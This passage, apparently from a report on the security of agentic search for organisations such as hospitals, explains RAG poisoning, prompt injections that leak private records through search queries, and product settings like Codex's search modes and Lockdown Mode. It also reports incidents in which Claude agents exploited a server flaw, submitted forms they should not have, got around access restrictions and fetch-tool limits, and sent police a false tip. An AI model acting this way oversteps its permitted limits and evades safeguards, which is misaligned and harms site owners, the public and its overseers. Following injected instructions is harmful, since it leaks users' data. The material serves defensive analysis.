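The attack success rate also understates the damage. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG made an agent using Qwen2.5-32B give the attacker's intended response only 8% of the time, but the share of correct responses fell from 68% to 44%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a similar problem with defences by comparing answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Some defences prevented certain attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without the defence, which a single success rate would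 hide.

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish documents the agent may find and can watch its queries through a public interface. Some commercial research products display such queries while they work. An attacker could usually do neither with a hospital library that only staff can edit and search. The library's search log would be useful to attackers as well as auditors, so the hospital should restrict who can read it.

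Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to real systems. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most studies use much simpler retrieval than deployed systems, which often split documents into pieces and re-sort the results. A planted document may not survive those steps intact. But the paper also develops an attack that accounts for them, so an operator shouldn't rely on them as a defence.

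### More documents, more exposure

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, makes the case that agents are more vulnerable, because every additional search is another chance to encounter an injection. If a share $p$ of the documents contains one and a model reads $n$ documents, the chance that it meets at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

if the documents are independent of each other. With an injection in one document out of a thousand, a pipeline that reads five documents has a 0.5% chance of meeting one. An agent that reads 116, about the most that GPT-5 received per question in Chen and colleagues' tests with BM25, has an 11% chance. If careful vetting reduced the share to one in a million, the agent's chance would be about 0.01%. On the web the real risk could be higher than the formula suggests, because attackers write pages for the queries they expect.

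Korn's results and this argument are compatible because they concern different attacks. Further searching may help against a false document, since it can find a true one that corrects it. But an injection works if the model follows it even once, so true documents may come too late.

Query autonomy has risks even in a corpus that nobody has tampered with. One is cost, which grows faster than the number of searches. An attacker can also drive it up. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, cites attacks that add logical contradictions to a knowledge base so that the model deliberates longer. In its developer guide, OpenAI calls a cap on tool calls the primary way to limit cost and delay. But an agent that uses up its capped searches on contradictions may still have no good answer.

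An agent can also search outside its task. Suppose a hospital puts guidelines and patient notes in one index. A simple pipeline searches only with the doctor's words, so a question about a dose would normally lead it to the guidelines. An agent might decide that the patient's psychiatric history is relevant and look it up, although the doctor never asked for it and may have no right to see it. The containment proof doesn't prevent this, because the notes are inside the corpus. The search tool should therefore apply the permissions of the person asking, so that no query can return a document that person couldn't open.

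### How a query can carry data out

A search query sends information to whoever runs the search service. OpenAI gives an example of data exfiltration in which an agent assesses potential customers by reading a company's internal customer records and searching the web for public background on each customer. An attacker sets up a page that ranks highly for one of these searches and hides a prompt injection in it. If the model follows the injected instructions, it includes the customer's record in a later web request, which sends the customer's name and email address outside the company.

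Willison (2026) describes the same combination of conditions in Claude's chat product, where the private data are memories of a user's past conversations. The table shows what the attack requires and what changes if the operator keeps the agent and the records but replaces web search with search over a closed corpus on the operator's own machines.

| What the leak needs | Web search | Closed corpus on the operator's machines |
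|---|---|---|
| Private data that the model can read | Present | Present |
| Hostile instructions in something it reads | Possible on any page an attacker controls | Less likely, but possible in a support request, for example |
| A request to an outside service, with contents chosen by the model | Present | **Removed** |

Closing the corpus makes hostile instructions less likely but does not rule them out. It also eliminates outgoing requests if no other tool can make them, though an injected instruction could still distort the answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, which limits browsing to cached pages, leaves the same risk because a cached page can also contain injected instructions.

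This leak depends on where the search runs as well as whether the documents are fixed. Ning and colleagues offer frozen copies of the web, which are closed corpora, but their search service runs on the researchers' servers. A hospital that used it would send its queries to an outside organisation.

When a fixed pipeline sends the user's question to Google, a malicious page can't change that request, because the code sets its contents before the page arrives. The pipeline leaks private data only if the question contains some. An agent writes its next query after reading both a private record and a web page, so either can influence what the query contains.

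The leak doesn't always need an attacker. The guide to connecting models notes that even an honest outside server may receive sensitive data in ordinary queries. For example, a model searching thoroughly might include a patient's rare diagnosis, age and home town in a query, which could identify the patient without giving a name.

A read-only search can still leak data, because the server's owner learns what the query contains. Tool designers tend to treat searching as harmless because it changes nothing on the server. OpenAI's deep-research guide requires developers to turn off human approval for connected search tools because searching and fetching are read-only. The same guide includes an example in which a malicious search tool returns no results, only a message asking for all the customer's details in the next query.

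One defence is to restrict the requests a model can make. According to Willison, Claude's tool for opening web pages accepts only exact addresses that the user entered or a companion search tool returned. The rule is meant to stop the model from putting private data in an address it builds, but another researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around it. OpenAI recommends checking the contents of tool calls with fixed patterns or a second language model, and acknowledges that no automated filter can catch everything. A fixed pattern can detect an email address, but probably not a description of the patient with the rare diagnosis.

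### Public research first, private research second

When a task involves sensitive data, OpenAI advises developers to split the work into two calls. In the first, the model searches the public web without access to the sensitive data. In the second, it can read that data and the notes from the first call but has no web access.

The order of the calls protects the records. In the first call, the model's only inputs are the user's question, the instructions and public pages, so by the data processing inequality, its web queries can't reveal more about a customer's record than those inputs do. This is true however well an attacker has written an injection, but only if nobody pastes the record into the question and the model keeps no memories of earlier private sessions.

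Notes from the first call may still carry hostile text into the second, where it can distort the answer or cause the model to include a link. OpenAI warns that a link's address, even for an image, can contain private data and send it out when somebody opens the link. Developers should therefore screen links before showing an answer to users.

Staging also rules out some useful chains of searches. Suppose a patient's record mentions an unusual implant and the model needs to check whether the manufacturer has recalled it. That web search depends on the record, so it can't happen in the first call, and the second call has no web access. A doctor could start a new public search for the implant without mentioning the patient. Or the hospital could download all recall notices every night and add them to its own corpus. The model could then read the record and search the notices in the same run,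 since none of its queries would leave the hospital.

### Reading a site and acting on it

A query to a stored index only returns documents and can't change the index, however badly the model words it. A live website is a running program that belongs to someone else, and a request to it can submit a form, place an order or exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four categories of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged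 that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The model left the contact fields blank and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

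Many of these incidents began as attempts to find information. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, that the agents' tasks involved finding resources online. Anthropic also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The account compares the cases to incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into websites while looking for information.

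Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Notimerica's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the suspension covers all of these evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Researchers already had a reason to test agents on stored pages, because the web contains the answers to many benchmarks. The incidents add another, but such tests can't show how an agent would behave on a live site with a form.

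Similar evidence comes from a hacking exercise, although it is less informative about ordinary search. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

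A closed corpus prevents unintended actions only if all the agent's tools are limited to reading. An agent that searches with command-line tools, like the one in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, could delete or edit files in the corpus unless the operator makes the folder read-only. OpenAI warns that a connected tool can change data even if its developer has marked it as read-only, so an operator should test whether the tool can make changes before giving it to an agent.

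An operator can decide separately who writes the queries and what can be searched, but has to assess the risks of the two choices together. Suppose the hospital tests an agent on its own library and a fixed pipeline on the web. In the first test, no query leaves the building and the agent has no website to act on. In the second, the programmers wrote every outside request. Both systems could pass, and the hospital would still not know whether the agent, once connected to the web, would send out a patient's details or submit a form.

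## How do current products set the two choices separately?

Several companies sell agents with a setting for what they search, so a hospital can make the two choices separately without building its own agent. It can switch the same agent from the live web to stored pages or a private library. The defaults differ between products, and customers don't control a provider's store of web pages.

### One coding agent, four search modes

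Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs programs and often has to look something up, such as how a software library works. OpenAI's *示例配置* ("Sample configuration") lists four values for Codex's web search setting: `disabled`, `cached`, `indexed` and `live`. The model writes the queries in every mode that allows searching, so the setting changes only the corpus.

In the default mode, `cached`, the agent searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains and receives stored results instead of live pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that stored results reduce exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content, but that users should still treat them as untrusted.

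That warning makes sense, because an attacker can publish a page and wait for OpenAI to index it. But cached mode should make some attacks harder. A website can't show the agent a different page from the one it showed OpenAI's crawler. The agent also sends the attacker's server no request whose URL could contain private data, although the query still goes to OpenAI.

Live mode fetches the most recent pages, which a programmer needs if a library changed yesterday, but those pages may contain malicious content. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Cymulate in which an attacker could use a crafted web page to run code on a Windows computer through Codex.

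Indexed mode is a compromise between the two. OpenAI describes it only briefly, as gating outside web access through the search index. Vaughan, who writes a blog about Codex, reports that the mode arrived on June 22, 2026, and that queries run live and return current results, but the agent can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server has approved. Users can't add addresses. Vaughan points out that the excerpts in the search results can still contain an injection. If the agent fetches approved pages live, it will also read anything their owners have added since the approval. But an injected instruction would have trouble sending data out in a made-up address, since an address containing a patient's name, for example, is unlikely to be on the approved list.

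Vaughan says that pages in cached mode are sanitised before the agent sees them, but OpenAI says only that they are pre-indexed. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that anyone has removed hostile text.

### Defaults that open the corpus

According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex enables web search by default for tasks on the user's own computer. Search defaults to cached mode only while Codex runs with restrictions. The option `--yolo` removes the approval prompts and the sandbox, which limits the files and networks that the agent's commands can reach. It also changes the search default to live, so a developer who uses it only to avoid approving commands also opens the corpus to live web results.

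OpenAI lets administrators prevent this by listing the search modes their organisation allows. A list containing only `cached` blocks live search even in sessions with full access. OpenAI (2026) reports that its own internal rules for Codex permit only cached search and that employees can't override this.

The search mode controls only the search tool. Codex can also run commands that download web pages. OpenAI keeps network access for commands off by default and has a separate setting for it, so if an operator selects `cached` but turns on network access for commands, the agent can still reach the live web. OpenAI's internal setup restricts both search and commands. It lists the destinations that commands may reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

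Developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's models get the opposite default from Codex. *Web search*, OpenAI's guide to its interface for agents, lists live, cached and disabled modes, and a developer who adds the search tool without naming a mode gets live search. The more general interface has a switch called `external_web_access`, which is also on by default. Moving a task from Codex to either interface can therefore open the corpus without anyone deciding to.

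The cache-only switch has no effect in `web_search_preview`, an older version of the search tool that always behaves as if live access were on. OpenAI's sample code for its deep-research models uses this older version, so a developer who copied the sample and added the switch would still be searching the live web.

These settings have one advantage over written instructions. The developer's code sends them as part of the request, so the model can't change them. OpenAI notes that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn on the search tool if the developer has left it out of the agent. An injected instruction to search the live web should fail for the same reason.

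The general interface also has settings for query autonomy. With the current search tool, the model decides whether to search, while an older chat interface searches before every answer. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can refine its searches as it reads. Developers can also raise the limit on how much search text such a model receives. None of these options requires live access. OpenAI's example of cache-only search uses GPT-6.2 Astra to find out when the Eiffel Tower opened, which old pages can answer as well as new ones.

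### ChatGPT on stored pages

ChatGPT has two ways to confine search to stored pages. One is offline web search, which OpenAI provides to some business, education, healthcare and government customers. The other is Lockdown Mode, a security setting meant to stop prompt injections from sending private data out.

Lockdown Mode changes both design choices. OpenAI limits browsing to cached pages and disables deep research and agent mode, the two ChatGPT features that work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI says the aim is to limit outgoing network requests. Deep research on cached pages would send no requests to the websites themselves, so this aim doesn't obviously require disabling it. OpenAI doesn't explain why deep research can't run on the cache.

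Some customers can have offline web search without the rest of Lockdown Mode. Most other features should then stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, but any that depend only on live search may work differently. OpenAI doesn't state whether deep research is one of them. It warns that the stored pages can still contain prompt injections, with or without the rest of Lockdown Mode.

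Both arrangements also have gaps that matter to an auditor. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so the agent may still be able to read a live outside source. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat. Offline web search may have no visible label, and OpenAI advises customers who want to confirm their exact configuration to ask their account team or OpenAI support. To know in June what ChatGPT could search in March, the hospital therefore needs a record of its settings as well as the chat.

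### Deep research without the web

OpenAI's interface for deep research requires the developer to specify the corpus in each request by attaching at least one source. A source can be web search, a private store of uploaded files or a connected server that supplies documents. Web search is optional, so a hospital could attach only its guideline library, and the model would plan and run repeated searches within that library alone.

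Whoever runs a connected server decides how open or closed it is. If the hospital runs the server and has it return only documents from the March snapshot, the agent searches a closed, versioned corpus. If another company runs it, that company decides what the model can read and can change the selection at any time.

The developer can also attach several sources at once. OpenAI's sample request combines web search with two private stores. This combination is convenient for market research but unsuitable for sensitive data, for which OpenAI advises making separate public and private calls.

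Before deep research starts, ChatGPT asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the request in more detail, using an intermediate model for each step. The research model therefore works from text the user didn't write, so an auditor who has only the user's question can't rerun the research from the same starting point. The developer interface leaves out both steps, so developers who want them have to add them and can log the rewritten request.

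### Agents for an organisation's own documents

Other products start from a private library. Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search*, from August 2026, describes a search loop over an index the customer has already built, in the cloud or on its own machines. The model has five tools, which let it search the whole index, open a document, move to a page or section, read what is there, and look for a pattern within the open document.

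Mistral illustrates the difference with a question about monthly US defence spending in 1953. A single search returned several Treasury bulletins that each covered part of the year, and the model found figures only for January to June. With the five tools, it searched again using words that pointed to the end of the year, found the February 1954 bulletin and read the page with all twelve months, which add up to $44,463 million. As with the perfume question, the second query depended on the first results.

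Mistral reports that accuracy rose from 26.7% to 86% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings, and from 6.3% to 51.9% on OfficeQA Pro, which has questions about large tables spread over several documents. Mistral contrasts its product with one-shot RAG, a fixed pipeline with a single search, so the 26.7% is probably that pipeline's accuracy.

But Mistral also reports fewer turns and fewer repeated searches, so at least some of its comparisons must involve a system that could already search more than once. Whichever baseline the 26.7% refers to, the new system could also open documents and read whole pages, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of query autonomy alone. Better use of documents also explained most of the gain in Li and colleagues' test of command-line tools. The gain on FinanceBench may also be larger because isolated chunks work poorly for financial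 tables. A hospital with short, clearly titled guidelines should expect a smaller gain.

Microsoft's Foundry IQ also runs an agentic loop over an organisation's own documents. The table places it and the other products on both axes.

| Product or mode | Who decides on the searches | What can be searched |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, `disabled` | Nobody; the search tool is off | Nothing through the search tool |
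| Codex, `cached` (default) | The model | OpenAI's stored web pages |
| Codex, `indexed` | The model | Current search results; only approved pages can be opened |
| Codex, `live` | The model | The live web |
| ChatGPT, offline web search | The model; the status of deep research is unclear | OpenAI's stored web pages |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | The model, without deep research or agent mode | OpenAI's stored web pages and any permitted apps |
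| OpenAI's deep-research interface | The model, up to a cap the developer can set | Any mix of the web, private stores and connected servers |
| Mistral Agentic Search | The model, with five tools | The organisation's own index |
| Microsoft Foundry IQ | An agentic loop | The organisation's own documents |

### Can a customer audit a provider's cache?

OpenAI's store of web pages is closed to live content, but it isn't a closed corpus for the customer, because OpenAI decides which pages it contains. The next table applies the seven boundary properties to this store, using OpenAI's customer guides to Codex, offline search and the search tool for developers.

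| Property | OpenAI's stored pages |
|---|---|
| Someone can list the corpus | OpenAI describes no list for customers |
| The version is pinned | OpenAI describes no way to select an earlier state |
| Returned documents lie inside the corpus | OpenAI enforces this, but the customer has no list to check against |
| Claims trace to documents | Partly: answers cite addresses, but not always the date of the stored page |
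| A run is repeatable | The customer can resend logged queries, but not to the same set of pages |
| Absence is verifiable | No |
| A deleted document is gone | OpenAI describes no way for customers to delete a page |

OpenAI may update some cached pages quickly and others on a different schedule, and it doesn't promise a refresh time for any particular URL. Two pages cited in the same answer could therefore have been stored weeks apart.

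Citations from an offline search link to the live page, but the model read a stored copy. If a doctor follows a link and finds a different dose from the one in the answer, the model may have made a mistake or the site may have edited the page. The date OpenAI stored the page would help distinguish the two, but OpenAI says results may not include it. For this reason, it advises against offline search when a customer needs audit-grade evidence of what a page contained at a given moment, and recommends uploaded files, official documents or archived records instead.

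Developers can get a more complete record of a search than ChatGPT users see. On request, OpenAI's search tool returns every URL the model consulted, usually a longer list than the citations, but the list doesn't preserve the text at those URLs. The search records usually include the queries, "but not always". Codex exports logs only if the customer turns this on, and the logs include only a snippet of each tool's output.

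A failed offline search is weak evidence that the information doesn't exist. If the hospital searches for a manufacturer's recall of an implant and finds nothing, there may be no recall notice, or the notice may be too new to be in the cache. The manufacturer's site may also block crawlers, require a login or build its pages with scripts, all of which OpenAI lists as common reasons for gaps in the cache.

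A withdrawn guideline on a public website is just as hard to remove. A developer can block up to 100 domains, but blocking the publisher's domain would keep its entire site out of future results, and copies of the guideline on other sites would remain.

With a private store, the hospital has the original files and can list them, fingerprint them and scan them for a drug's name. It needs its own program for the scan, because the pattern search that Mistral gives the model works only within a document the model has opened. The hospital also has to keep track of versions itself. Requests to OpenAI's deep-research interface name each private store by an identifier, so the hospital could create a new store every month, keep the old ones and send a question from March to the March store. The documents would then stay the same, but if OpenAI changed how its file search ranks results, the same query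 could return different passages from them.

A hospital that connects its own server can keep the document snapshot and the ranking method fixed, because its own program controls both. The model would still run at OpenAI, which would receive every query and every passage returned.
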